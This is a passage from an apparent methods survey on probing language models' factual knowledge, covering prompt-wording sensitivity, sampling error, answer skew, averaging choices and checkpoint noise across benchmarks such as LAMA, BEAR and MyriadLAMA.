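Even these standard deviations are surprisingly large. If each of the 24,643 questions had received its prompt independently, the standard deviation couldn't have exceeded about 0.3 points. It was 3.5 points, which suggests that all questions of a relation shared a template within each draw. Most probes also do this, so the 3.5-point figure is the relevant one for them.

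The share of facts answered correctly with at least one prompt hardly depended on the examples, while the average accuracy more than doubled. Zhao and colleagues interpret this share as an approximate upper limit on the facts that a model contains, but it may well be too high. If a model had a 1% chance of guessing a fact with each prompt, and the guesses were independent, 263 prompts would produce at least one correct answer for 93% of the facts. Real guesses aren't independent, since a model tends to repeat its answers, but some of the 87.6% must still be luck. The scores for the best templates are also somewhat inflated, because Zhao and colleagues chose those templates using the same facts they scored them on.

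Larger models were more accurate but no less sensitive to which probe sentences were drawn when the prompt contained no examples. On the handwritten templates, the standard deviation was 2.5 points for Llama 2 7B, 2.6 for Llama 2 13B and 2.8 for Llama 2 70B. The paper's text gives figures of over 20 points for these models, but those are ranges. Llama 3 70B had a standard deviation of 2.8 points without examples and 0.2 points with four examples in the same template.

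Llama 3 70B's average accuracy in that last setting was 82.1%, but its consistency was only 46%. These figures are hard to reconcile because, by the limits given above, two prompts that are each right for 82.1% of the questions must both be right for at least 64%. Two correct answers can still differ, because MyriadLAMA accepts several objects for some questions and several names for one object, such as "UK" and "Britain". This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, so the consistency scores are less informative than the standard deviations.

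The wording also affected which model came first. With the single template per relation from an earlier version of LAMA, BERT-large scored 24.5%, slightly ahead of a variant trained to restore whole words. When scores were averaged over MyriadLAMA's prompts, the variant led with 13.6% to BERT-large's 11.0%.

BERT-large's accuracy varied more with the template than with the subject's name. Zhao and colleagues found that it ranged from 7% to 16% when they changed only the name, and from 0.1% to 37% when they changed only the template. But some of the templates also change the meaning. One template for a person's place of death is "X spent the last years of life in Y", and one for countries that share a border is "You can go through X to reach Y". A model could reasonably give different answers for these templates, so the spread overstates the effect of wording alone, especially at the lower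 end.

MyriadLAMA also shows that automatic paraphrases can make a model look more stable than it is. BERT-large gave the same answer to 29% of prompt pairs when both templates came from the same handwritten sentence, but only to 11% when they came from different ones. Nineteen rewrites of one sentence therefore cover a narrower range of wordings than nineteen separately written sentences would.

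### Added information and natural sentences

Paraphrases usually differ in several ways at once. *Dissecting Paraphrases* (Linzbach, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) separates two of them, grammar and added information. Its probe, ConPare-LAMA, has 34 million prompts for 60 relations, all built on the same pattern. The simple prompt is "Paris is the capital of ____". Others add the type of the subject, the object or both, either in a clause ("Paris is a city and is the capital of ____") or as a noun next to the name ("The city Paris is the capital of ____").

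RoBERTa-base got 6,105 facts from Wikidata right with the simple prompt. Of these, it still got 80% right in all three versions of the prompt with added clauses, but only 54% in all three versions with added nouns. The percentages were almost the same for BERT and for LUKE, a version of RoBERTa with extra training on entities. Grammar therefore made a considerable difference even when the added information was the same.

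Average accuracy can rise even when a model loses many of the facts it had got right. RoBERTa scored 20.7% with the simple prompt, 26.9% with a noun added to describe the subject and 25.7% with one added to describe the object. Yet 46% of the facts it got right with the simple prompt were wrong with at least one of the other two.

Many subjects and objects fit several types. For each fact, Linzbach and colleagues chose the type that made the correct answer most probable, and they reused those choices in the version with both types. Someone who doesn't know the answer can't choose types this way, so ordinary prompts with added information might be less stable than these results suggest.

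Researchers can also hide the object in an existing sentence instead of using a template. Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, compared the two approaches with 16 BERT-type models and ten datasets. Two of LAMA's datasets contain natural sentences for the same facts as the templates, so the two approaches can be compared directly. On the larger one, BERT-large scored 72% with natural sentences and 30% with templates. The averages over all 16 models were 21% and 11%.

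The natural sentences often contain clues. One gives a singer's birthday and birthplace and hides only the year. The sentences also come from Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's pretraining data, so BERT-large may have completed some of them from memory. That would count as encoding a fact in the sense of *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, but not as knowing it. The 72% therefore doesn't show that templates miss more than half of BERT-large's knowledge.

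Switching from natural sentences to templates also changed the models' ranking. RoBERTa-large fell from seventh of 16 to twelfth. On the smaller dataset, RoBERTa-base rose from twelfth to seventh. The leading models' ranks were more stable, with BERT-large first on general facts and PubMedBERT on biomedical ones.

Shaier and colleagues also collected 88,666 sentences from PubMed abstracts and hid the name of a gene or chemical in each. The models averaged 12% on the genes and 18% on the chemicals, compared with about 1% or less on two template-based biomedical probes. These sentences differ from the templates in both facts and wording, so the gap can't measure the effect of either alone.

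### Do probing methods agree on what a model knows?

Some methods estimate whether a model knows the answer to a question, for example from its confidence, so that the model can decline to answer when it doesn't know. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) tested six such methods on models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of two multiple-choice tests, MMLU (academic subjects) and HellaSwag (everyday situations). They then changed the prompts in ways that don't affect what the model has learned, by adding spaces or typing errors, shuffling the answer options or putting a solved example before the question.

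They counted the questions that a method marked as known both before and after a change, and divided that by the number it marked as known at least once. They did the same for questions marked as unknown, then combined the two results with a harmonic mean. A value of 1 means the verdicts were identical. Shuffling the options of the MMLU questions gave values from 0.27 to 0.79 for the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

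Part of this instability arises because the models' answers change between versions. Among questions that a method marked as known in both versions, Mistral-7B kept its answer in 53% to 73% of cases, depending on the method. OLMo-2-7B kept its answer in only 10% to 26% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from choosing randomly among four options. Ranking complete statements, as BEAR does, avoids this problem because the options have no order.

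Different methods sometimes gave almost opposite results for the same model. With Mistral-7B on HellaSwag, a method that asked the model how confident it was and one that added "none of the above" to the options agreed on only 7% of the questions, compared with 54% on MMLU. The low agreement probably reflects the methods more than the model's knowledge. The confidence method needs a threshold, and Zhao, Köksal and colleagues found that the usual procedure sometimes set it so high or so low that the method rejected or accepted nearly every question. When they replaced extreme thresholds with 0.5, the method's stability under shuffled options on HellaSwag rose from 0.05 to 0.48.

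This study also contains a real example of an overall score staying the same while individual verdicts changed. One method asks the model to judge whether its own answer was right. With Mistral-7B on MMLU, the method's overall score for detecting unknown answers was 0.50 before any changes and still 0.50 after adding spaces, shuffling options or inserting typing errors. But the overlap between its verdicts before and after shuffling was only 0.46.

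Larger models weren't reliably more stable. The method with the "none of the above" option was most stable with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and less stable with the 70-billion-parameter one. PROOF's comparison of two instructions showed that wording also matters for somewhat newer models, but it changed the instruction for the whole test and didn't paraphrase individual facts.

### Counting only facts that are right every time

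A stricter score counts a fact only if the model gets it right with every template. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), a study of how training sentences affect a model's answers, applied this rule to BEAR. GPT-2 small scored 7.1% and GPT-2 medium 10.1%. Wiland and colleagues, who averaged over the three templates, had reported 13.5% and 19.0% for the same models. The stricter scores are roughly half as high, although some of the difference could come from how the two groups ran the probe.

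All-templates scoring also lowers BEAR's chance level from 4.7% to 0.04% if a model guesses anew for each template. But models often repeat the same answer. If a model ignored the wording and picked one option at random for each fact, it would give that answer on all three templates, and its chance level would still be 4.7%. The rule therefore protects mainly against answers that depend on the wording and does little about answers a model repeats regardless of it.

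Answers can still switch between right and wrong under this rule when the model changes. Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that supported facts the first model had learned. On 3,221 facts that Wikipedia covers well, the first model's accuracy was 20.5% and the second's was 3.2 points lower, a net loss of about 103 facts. The second model lost 261 facts, so it must have gained about 158 that the first had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of rival answers. For example, a model trained on fewer sentences about Warsaw could correctly name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. The two models also saw their training text in different orders, which alone may have changed some answers.

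The strict score is useful alongside the average because it shows whether a model gets the same facts right with every template. If a model has 40% accuracy with each of three templates, a strict score of 38% means it gets nearly the same facts right each time, while a strict score of 5% would mean most of its correct answers depend on the wording.

### Drawing other facts

Suppose the wording stays the same but the facts are a random sample from a larger pool. A score based on n facts then has a standard error of

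SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of facts that the model would get right in the whole pool. Since p is unknown, researchers use the measured score in its place. BEAR has about 150 facts for a typical relation. At a score of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 150), or about 4 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 42% to 58%.

| Number of facts | Standard error at a score of 50% | 95% confidence interval |
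|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6.5 points | 37% to 63% |
| 150 | 4.1 points | 42% to 58% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 47% to 53% |
| 7,731 | 0.6 points | 49% to 51% |

BERT-base's fall from 63% to 20% on capitals is therefore far too large to be explained by chance in which facts were sampled. A 4-point change in a single BEAR relation could easily be explained that way. For BEAR as a whole, the sampling of facts contributes about 0.5 points to the uncertainty of Llama-2-13B's score, half as much as the choice of templates.

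The formula assumes that the facts are drawn independently and that each is counted once. Three templates for 150 facts give 450 answers, but the three answers about each fact aren't independent. Putting 450 into the formula would lower the standard error to 2.4 points. If the model gives the same answer to all three templates for each fact, the correct standard error is still 4.1 points, because the extra answers add no information about other facts.

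The bootstrap gives a 95% interval for the score without a special formula. A computer draws 150 facts at random with replacement from the original 150, so some appear several times and others not at all. It keeps each fact's answers to all templates together and recalculates the score. After thousands of repetitions, the interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the scores. The same procedure works for consistency and all-templates scores.

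If a score covers several relations, the resampling should be done within each relation, so that every new sample has the same mix of relations. This can make the interval much narrower. Suppose 75 facts come from a relation where the model scores 90% and 75 from one where it scores 10%. The overall score is 50%, but the standard error is only 2.4 points, because the mix of easy and hard facts doesn't vary. The interval then applies only to new facts from those two relations, not to other relations, whose scores may be very different.

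Neither method corrects for a biased selection of facts. For most relations in BEAR, Wiland and colleagues preferred subjects with many Wikipedia page views. They also published a larger version, with 40,916 facts from 78 relations, that includes more obscure facts. Llama-2-13B scored 66.9% on the standard version and 42.0% on the larger one. The larger version also has more answer options, but its chance level is only 2.2 points lower, so fewer lucky guesses can't account for the drop. A standard error of half a point measures how the score would vary across similarly well-known facts, so it doesn't cover the 25-point drop when more obscure facts are included.

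The models' ranking changed much less than their scores. Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B were the top three in both versions. Further down, RoBERTa-large overtook GPT-2 large, and BERT-base overtook OPT-350M and GPT-2 medium. These models scored within a few points of one another in the standard version.

### Comparing two models on the same facts

Two models being compared should answer the same questions, because some facts are easier than others for both models. If each model has its own sample, one may get easier facts. With a shared sample, an unusually easy or hard set of facts shifts both scores, and the shift largely cancels out of the difference.

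Let b be the number of facts that only model A gets right, and c the number that only model B gets right. The facts that both get right, or both get wrong, don't contribute to the difference. With n facts in total, the difference between the scores is (c − b)/n, and its standard error is

SE = √( b + c − (c − b)²/n ) / n

Suppose model A gets 75 of 150 facts right and model B gets 84, so B leads by 6 percentage points. If the models had been tested on separate samples of facts, the standard error of the difference would be 5.8 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance. The table shows two ways the same scores could arise when both models are tested on the same facts.

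| | Similar models | Dissimilar models |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 45 |
| Only A right | 3 | 30 |
| Only B right | 12 | 39 |
| Both wrong | 63 | 36 |
| Lead of B | 6 points | 6 points |
| Standard error of the lead | 2.5 points | 5.5 points |

For the similar models, the lead is more than twice its standard error. By McNemar's test, which considers only the facts on which the models differ, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 12 would occur about 3.5% of the time if neither model were better. Elazar and colleagues used this test to compare BERT-base before and after their consistency training. For the dissimilar models, testing both on the same facts hardly reduces the standard error, and the lead could easily be due to chance.

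The same reasoning applies to the templates. If one model is tested with "is the capital of" and another with "has its governmental seat in", the wording may decide which scores higher. Using the same template for both removes this difference, but the template can still lower one model's score more than the other's. With the governmental-seat wording, BERT-base lost two thirds of its correct answers and Llama 2 lost none, so a comparison using only that template would greatly exaggerate Llama 2's lead in knowledge of capitals.

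## Do different types of relation give the same picture?

Scores usually vary far more between relations than between wordings or samples of facts. With LAMA's templates, BERT-large got an average of 48.1% of ParaRel's facts right across 31 relations. Elazar and colleagues report a spread of ±26.1 points between relations, presumably a standard deviation. Some of that spread may reflect what the model has learned, but some relations are also easier for reasons that have little to do with knowledge.

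### Six relations in recent models

AKBC (2026), a workshop on automated knowledge base construction, ran a contest in which teams had to list every correct object for a given subject and relation. The contest covered six relations, and the teams' models could have at most 32 billion parameters and couldn't look anything up. The number of correct objects ranges from none, for the land neighbours of Mauritius, to hundreds, for the winners of some awards.

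The score for each subject is called F1. If a model lists |S| objects, the database lists |G|, and T of them match, then

F1 = 2T / (|S| + |G|)

An empty list scores 1 if there is no correct object and 0 otherwise. A number counts as correct if it is within 5% of the database's value.

Bui, Do and Nguyen (2026), in *REAP*, used a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and wrote separate instructions for each relation. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, compared two versions of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3: the base version, which has only been pretrained, and the chat version, which Google trained further to follow instructions. The table gives their average F1 in percent, and the last row is the plain average of the six relations.

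| Relation | Subjects | Mistral 24B | Gemma 3, chat | Gemma 3, base | Base minus chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries bordering a country | 67 | 95 | 94.6 | 95.8 | 1.2 |
| Stock exchanges listing a company | 100 | 73 | 78.4 | 87.2 | 8.8 |
| Area of a place | 100 | 77 | 61.7 | 82.0 | 20.3 |
| City where a person died | 100 | 53 | 48.0 | 57.0 | 9.0 |
| Winners of an award | 10 | 37 | 27.1 | 33.8 | 6.7 |
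| Capacity of a venue | 98 | 23 | 16.0 | 31.6 | 15.6 |
| All subjects | 475 | 62 | 56.8 | 68.4 | 11.6 |
| Average of the six relations | | 59.7 | 54.3 | 64.6 | 10.3 |

The Mistral model's scores on its best and worst relations differ by 72 points, whereas Bui and colleagues saw its overall score vary by only about half a point between runs. The form of the answer can't explain all of this difference, because areas and capacities are both numbers with the same 5% tolerance, yet the base version of Gemma scored 82.0% on areas and 31.6% on capacities. Bui and colleagues found that their model often confused a venue with a larger one of a similar name in the same city.

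Which relation scores higher also depends on the prompt. On a separate set of validation questions, the Mistral model scored 98% on borders and 82% on areas with the full instructions. When Bui and colleagues asked directly for a formatted answer, without step-by-step reasoning, it scored 27% on borders and 55% on areas.

### Answer options and skewed answers

BEAR's relations have between 5 and 60 options, so the same score can be good on one relation and poor on another. The correction for chance that PROOF uses turns a score of 30% into 28.8% with 60 options but only 12.5% with 5.

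*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) shows how much the answer options can affect results. It tested models on 2,146 questions from six categories. Small models hardly ever produced the right answer in some categories, including who wrote a book and who founded a company. When models only had to choose between the right answer and a random wrong one, every model scored at least 50% in every category. The study treats this as a sign that the models favour the right answer, but guessing would also give 50%, so the lowest of these scores are very weak evidence for that.

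*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) used a different kind of probe, classifiers trained on signals from inside a model. The range of possible objects also predicted how well these classifiers performed.

The uneven distribution of LAMA's answers is especially clear in its continent relation, where "Antarctica" is the answer for 72% of the facts. A program that always gives this answer therefore scores 72%, far above chance. Wiland and colleagues trace this to random sampling from Wikidata, which brought in many obscure islands, such as Umber Island and Brooklyn Island. The skew also differs greatly between relations. On ParaRel, always naming the most common object scores 23.1% on average, with a spread of ±21.0 points across relations.

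BEAR avoids the problem by giving every answer in a relation the same number of subjects. With six continents as the possible answers, a program that always gives the same one scores only 17%. Ploner and colleagues report that on this balanced version, Mistral-7B scored 98%, GPT-2 62% and RoBERTa-base 45%.

They also averaged the probabilities that each model gave to the continents. RoBERTa-base favoured South America and Antarctica, and GPT-2 favoured Europe. On LAMA's list, these preferences would raise RoBERTa-base's score and lower GPT-2's, even if both models had learned the locations of the same places. But a preference doesn't have to cause errors. Mistral-7B favoured Europe even more than GPT-2 did when the subject was a vague phrase such as "it" or "the region", yet it placed almost all real subjects on the right continent.

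Researchers can also correct for skew without discarding any facts. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, calculate accuracy separately for each answer and then average the results. Suppose a model is right for 90% of the places in Antarctica and 50% of the places on each of the other five continents. With LAMA's skew, it scores 0.72 × 90 + 0.28 × 50, or 78.8%. Averaging over the six answers gives 56.7%. However, an answer with very few subjects counts as much as the others, so a few lucky guesses can noticeably change the result.

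### Names that reveal the answer

Some subjects in LAMA, as in MedLAMA, contain their own answer. For example, the Apple Watch is made by Apple, and a model could give the same answer for an invented product called the Apple Toaster. This is common when the relation is between a product and its company, but the name of a country rarely contains its continent.

Wiland and colleagues removed these subjects from BEAR by looking for shared tokens and similar spellings. They then compared LAMA and BEAR on the relations in both, using the same templates and ranking method. bert-base-cased, the BERT-base model that distinguishes capital letters, did very well on LAMA's manufacturer relation and much worse on BEAR's.

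The fall can't all be attributed to revealing names, because BEAR also has balanced answers and different subjects. Wiland and colleagues give both the balancing and the names as reasons why BEAR is harder. Over all the relations in each probe, this model scored 40.5% on LAMA and 18.4% on BEAR with the ranking method. To isolate the effect of names, a study would have to remove the revealing subjects and change nothing else, as the hard sets in MedLAMA roughly do.

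### Several correct answers, and long ones

A relation can also look hard because the probe marks correct answers as wrong. Wiland and colleagues checked 100 random facts from LAMA and 100 from the larger version of BEAR. About 35% of the LAMA questions in the sample had more than one correct answer among the options, compared with 11% of the BEAR questions. For example, Germany has nine neighbours. If a probe accepts only one of them, a model that ranks all nine above the other options, but in random order, will be marked right one time in nine.

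*Extracting Multi-valued Relations from Language Models* (2023) scored BERT on full lists of answers for seven relations. The study cut off BERT's ranked list where F1 was highest, so the scores show how well BERT could do with the best possible cutoff. With the study's own prompts, this F1 ranged from 25.7% for the neighbours of states to 83.6% for the official languages of countries. BERT was much better at getting one answer right than at getting the full list. For the languages people speak, its first answer was correct for 92.5% of people, but its best F1 was 72.8%. For people's occupations, the figures were 59.0% and 33.2%.

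Restricting a probe to single-token answers also affects some relations more than others. For RoBERTa-base, it excludes 45% of LAMA's facts about official languages, 90% of those about capitals and all of those about musical instruments. The facts that remain may be unusually easy or hard.

Ranking complete statements keeps these facts, but answer length can still matter. Wiland and colleagues found that averaging the tokens' log-probabilities tended to give worse results than adding them up. They explain this with the words "gift", which is one token, and "souvenir", which BERT splits into three. If "gift" has a log-probability of −4 and the parts of "souvenir" have −6, −1 and −0.1, the sum for "souvenir" is −7.1, which makes it about 22 times less likely than "gift". But its average is −2.4, which would rank it first. The last parts of a long word are easy to predict from its beginning,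 so they pull the average up. This error is most likely in relations whose options vary widely in length.

### How often the facts occur in training text

BERT's best F1 for borders was 72.8% for countries but 25.7% for states. Both cases involve the same kind of relation, so the gap probably has more to do with the subjects than with the relation type. *Extracting Multi-valued Relations from Language Models* attributes the gap to the many little-known states on its list and reports that answers were generally better for popular subjects.

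*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) ran a more controlled test, training models equally often on five relations (capitals, currencies, populations, founders of organisations and birth years), with 200 facts for each. All these facts appeared as plain statements. One model had earlier been trained on other facts only as statements, and another had been trained on those other facts in five different forms.

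| Relation | Trained wording | List request, statements only before | List request, five forms before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 98.3% | 0.2% | 97.0% |
| Currency | 99.5% | 0.4% | 98.9% |
| Population | 99.1% | 3.8% | 99.1% |
| Founder | 99.2% | 0.1% | 98.9% |
| Birth year | 98.7% | 34.4% | 98.2% |

The first column of percentages is for the model that had seen only statements. With equal exposure, the five relations scored within about one point of one another in the trained wording. When the question was phrased as a list request, birth years scored far higher than the rest, apparently because a year is an easy continuation after a colon. Earlier training with other forms almost removed this difference. The experiment can't show how much of the gap between relations in ordinary models comes from exposure, but it shows that large gaps can arise between facts that a model has seen equally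 often.

Indirect questions also lower scores more for some relations than for others. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compared direct questions with ones that refer to the subject through a context. Scores fell most for capitals, native languages and headquarters, and hardly at all for continents. The ranking of relations by score could therefore change with the wording, even if the subjects stayed the same.

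Most developers don't publish their training text, so it is difficult to count how often facts occur in it. Mehri and Schütze counted the subjects' names in Dolma, a large open collection of pretraining text, and averaged log₁₀(1 + count) over each relation. The logarithm keeps a few very common names from dominating the average. This average is only a rough guide, because most of the eleven models they tested were trained on other collections, and because it counts mentions of Uganda rather than sentences that give Uganda's capital.

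### One-to-one and many-to-one relations

Comparisons between relation types depend heavily on which facts the probe contains. Wiland and colleagues report separate scores for both versions of BEAR.

| Model | BEAR, one-to-one | BEAR, many-to-one | Larger BEAR, one-to-one | Larger BEAR, many-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 66.5% | 67.0% | 54.3% | 41.2% |
| BERT-base | 15.0% | 18.8% | 11.5% | 9.4% |
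| GPT-2 small | 9.4% | 14.0% | 5.8% | 6.5% |
| Random guessing | 1.7% | 5.1% | 0.5% | 2.7% |

In the standard version, 18 of the 22 models scored lower on one-to-one relations than on many-to-one relations. Much of this difference reflects chance. After correction for chance, Llama-2-13B's small gap reverses, with scores of 65.9% on one-to-one relations and 65.2% on many-to-one relations. GPT-2's gap shrinks from 4.6 to 1.6 points.

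In the larger version, 21 of the 22 models scored higher on one-to-one relations than on many-to-one relations, although random guessing would still score higher on the many-to-one relations. Llama-2-13B's gap was 13 points. The likely reason is that the two versions test different facts. In the standard version, Wiland and colleagues favoured the most viewed subjects only in many-to-one relations, and chose at random among reasonably well-known subjects in one-to-one relations. The larger version's subjects are more obscure, and it has 18 additional many-to-one relations. Neither version shows that one type of relation is inherently easier for a model to learn.

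### Averaging over facts or over relations

Whether a score averages over facts, like BEAR's, or over relations, like LAMA's, can decide which of two models comes first, as in this invented example:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Relation with 900 facts | 60% | 55% |
| Relation with 100 facts | 20% | 50% |
| Average over facts | 56.0% | 54.5% |
| Average over relations | 40.0% | 52.5% |

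Model A gets 540 + 20 = 560 of the 1,000 facts right, and model B gets 495 + 50 = 545. Model A is slightly better on the large relation and far worse on the small one, but the small one has little weight in the average over facts.

The same thing happened in the 2025 edition of the contest, where all teams had to use Qwen3-8B. In *LM-KBC 2025*, Kalo, Razniewski and colleagues rank systems by their average score over subjects. The system "Prompt optimization" scored 21.6%, just ahead of the organisers' baseline at 21.2%. Averaging each system's six per-relation scores instead puts the baseline ahead, with 22.4% to 17.9%.

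The system seems to have returned an empty list very often. It scored 39.0% on stock exchanges and 52.0% on cities of death, where an empty list is often correct, but 0% on awards and capacities and 3.0% on areas. On borders, the baseline scored 70.3%, compared with the system's 13.4%. Borders have 67 subjects and stock exchanges have 100, so borders gain weight when every relation counts equally.

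The number of facts in each relation usually reflects how the probe was built. According to Wiland and colleagues, WikiUNI, a version of LAMA with balanced answers, takes more than half of its facts from 7 of its 41 relations. BEAR's 14 one-to-one relations make up 23% of its relations but 11% of its facts. Averaging over facts makes sense if the facts occur in the proportions a user will need. If the proportions are accidental, weighting relations equally is easier to defend, although a relation with ten awards then counts as much as one with 100 companies.

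Elazar and colleagues use "macro" for an average over relations, while Bui and colleagues use it for an average over subjects, so papers should state which average they use.

### A fixed list or a sample of relations

The uncertainty of an average score depends on the claim it supports. If a team wants to fill six particular columns of a database, its list of relations is fixed, so new facts might change its score but new relations are irrelevant. Someone who says that one model "knows more facts" than another usually means facts of many kinds, including relations that the probe doesn't contain, so the tested relations are a sample from a wider class.

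If R relations are a random sample and their scores have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of their average is

SE = s / √R

For BERT-large on ParaRel, the standard error is 26.1/√31, or about 4.7 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39% to 58%. Treating the facts as independent would give a much narrower interval, from 47.5% to 48.7%, because the standard error would be √(0.481 × 0.519 / 26,813), or 0.3 points. This calculation is approximate, since the 26,813 facts in ParaRel include some from many-to-many relations that the average leaves out.

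Facts from the same relation tend to be similarly easy or hard, so thousands of them add little information about other relations. For a claim about relations in general, ParaRel's facts provide only about as much information as 113 independent facts. The standard error would barely fall if each relation had twice as many facts, but doubling the number of relations would reduce it to about 3.3 points.

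The formula assumes that relations are selected at random, which is rare in practice. To build BEAR, Wiland and colleagues started with 234 relations from an earlier probe and removed two thirds of them by hand. They dropped relations whose answers change quickly, such as where a person lives, and ones with incomplete answers in Wikidata, such as the materials of an object. A standard error for BEAR can at best apply to relations that would pass the same selection. Kalo and colleagues chose their six relations because they were challenging and different from one another, so it is better to treat those six as a fixed list than as a random sample.

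Mehri and Schütze tested whether models learn a new relation better when a simple classifier can read the answers of a related, older one from the model's vectors. They treated the relations as a sample and computed bootstrap confidence intervals by resampling relations instead of facts. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation was 0.90 ± 0.05 with 70 relations and 0.87 ± 0.14 with 17 of them. But six of their relations describe the same pool of 300 towns, so the relations aren't fully independent and the true uncertainty may be larger.

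### Comparing two models on the same relations

Testing two models on the same relations removes much of this uncertainty, because shared difficulty cancels out of the difference, just as it does with shared facts. The interaction remains, because a relation can be harder for one model than for the other. For models A and B on relation r,

score(A, r) − score(B, r) = average lead of A + interaction on r + noise

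The standard error of the average lead is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √R.

In the Gemma comparison, the base version leads by an average of 10.3 points over the six relations. The lead has a standard deviation of 6.7 points across relations, so the standard error is 2.8 points. Khalil and Mourad tested both versions on the same six relations. If they had used a separate sample of six for each version, the standard error would have been 16.7 points, too large to distinguish the lead from chance. Even with the same relations, the 95% interval for a wider class of relations runs from about 3 to 17 points. Six relations are very few, and these six aren't a random sample.

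The base version's lead over the chat version ranges from 1.2 points on borders to 20.3 on areas. Part of this range comes from a ceiling, because the chat version scored 94.6% on borders and the base version could lead by at most 5.4 points. The sampling of subjects also contributes, but the lead on areas has a standard error of roughly 4 to 6 points, which is too small to explain the difference between 1.2 and 20.3. The leads don't measure the effect of Google's chat training alone, because Khalil and Mourad used a different prompting system for each version. When they ran both versions through the same system, the base version's overall lead was 8.5 points.

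The leading system can also differ from one relation to another. In the 2025 contest, the winning system led on only three of the six relations, and three other systems led on one each.

### What a report by relation should contain

A table of scores by relation is only useful if readers can tell why a score is high or low. For each relation, it should include the following:

| Information | What readers can check with it |
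|---|---|
| Number of facts and answer options | Sampling error and chance level |
| Share of facts with the most common answer | Whether the model beats a program that always gives that answer |
| Accuracy over facts and averaged over answers | Effect of skewed answers |
| Accuracy without revealing names | Effect of word matching |
| Share of questions with no correct answer or several | Gains from empty lists and losses from rejected answers |
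| Answer length and scoring rule | Advantage for short or long answers |
| Page views or counts in training text | Whether the subjects are equally well known |
| Score with each template | Whether a single wording caused a low score |

Researchers should report the overall score with both averages and a standard error, and say whether the error covers new facts or new relations. When they compare two models, they should also give the lead on every relation, so that readers can give more weight to the relations they need. Grouping scores by topic also helps, but it can hide differences within a topic. Ploner and colleagues' software reports scores by topic, relation type and single relation. By default it also saves the model's answer to every question, so other researchers can calculate any of these figures later.

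## How much do scores move between checkpoints of one pretraining run?

A probe score can change between two checkpoints because the model has learned or lost facts in a way that lasts, which produces a trend. The score can also change because the latest training steps shifted the weights just enough to flip some answers that were nearly tied, and these may soon flip back. This second kind of change is noise, and you can't distinguish it from a trend with only two checkpoints.

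*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares the grammar test scores of models that first trained on artificial data with those of models that didn't. At step 10,000, a 500-million-parameter model with the extra training led by 2.93 points. But over six checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 10,000, it trailed by an average of 0.28 points and led at only two.

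### Early results from RoBERTa

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, retrained RoBERTa-base for a million steps and probed about 62 checkpoints, saved every 20,000 steps and more often near the start. On linguistic tests, such as identifying parts of speech, 97% of the improvement came in the first 20% of training. On most tests of facts and common sense, including parts of LAMA, the model needed more than half of the training to reach 97% of its best score, and its progress was less steady.

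Factual scores also depended most on the training text. Liu and colleagues trained separate models on Wikipedia, news and stories, with about 12 gigabytes of each. The Wikipedia model learned LAMA's facts faster than the news model, and the stories model learned them very slowly. This is unsurprising, since the factual questions come from Wikipedia. Cutting the Wikipedia text to 4 gigabytes made little difference, but a 36-gigabyte mixture of all three kinds gave better results.

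Noise could explain part of the apparent delay for facts. Suppose a score has levelled off at 30%, with a standard deviation of 1 point between checkpoints. The best of 50 such checkpoints would typically score about 32.2%, and 97% of that is 31.3%. Only about one checkpoint in ten would reach this level by chance. The score would therefore seem to take another 200,000 steps to level off, a fifth of the run, although the model had stopped improving. Liu and colleagues smoothed their published curves, so we can't tell from them how large this effect was.

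A year earlier, Chiang, Huang and Lee found that factual knowledge in a similar model, ALBERT, didn't generally improve during pretraining. Liu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of questions. The earlier study used only some of LAMA's Wikidata relations. RoBERTa's scores on those relations also levelled off quickly, while its scores on other parts of LAMA kept rising. Whether a model still appears to be learning facts can therefore depend on which relations the probe uses.

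### Noise compared with differences between models

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured how much checkpoint noise affects comparisons between models. They tested 30 benchmarks of question answering, mathematics and programming. Their measure of noise is the relative standard deviation over a model's final n checkpoints:

noise = s / ū, where s = √( Σᵢ (uᵢ − ū)² / (n − 1) )

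Here uᵢ is the score at checkpoint i and ū is the average of these scores. Signal measures how far apart different models are. It is the largest difference between the final scores of any two models, divided by the average score of all the models:

signal = maxⱼ,ₖ |mⱼ − mₖ| / m̄

Suppose a group of models averages 50%, with 10 points between the best and the worst, and one model's final checkpoints average 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The signal is 10/50 = 0.20 and the noise is 0.5/50 = 0.01, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.20/0.01 = 20. Some comparisons within the group may still be unreliable, because two of the models might be only half a point apart.

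On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions, the highest and lowest scores among the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model were 1.7 points apart. The highest and lowest of 30 normally distributed values are typically about 4.1 standard deviations apart, so this range suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 points. A one-point lead at the final checkpoint could therefore easily be partly noise.

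The next table gives results for four of the benchmarks. Heineman and colleagues measured noise across the final 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2 models, saved 1,000 steps apart, and signal across other models trained with similar amounts of compute. TriviaQA and Jeopardy, which ask for short answers to trivia questions, are the closest to a knowledge probe.

| Benchmark | Noise, 1.5B model | Noise, 32B model | Ratio, 1.5B | Ratio, 32B |
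|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1.5% | 0.2% | 28.2 | 27.2 |
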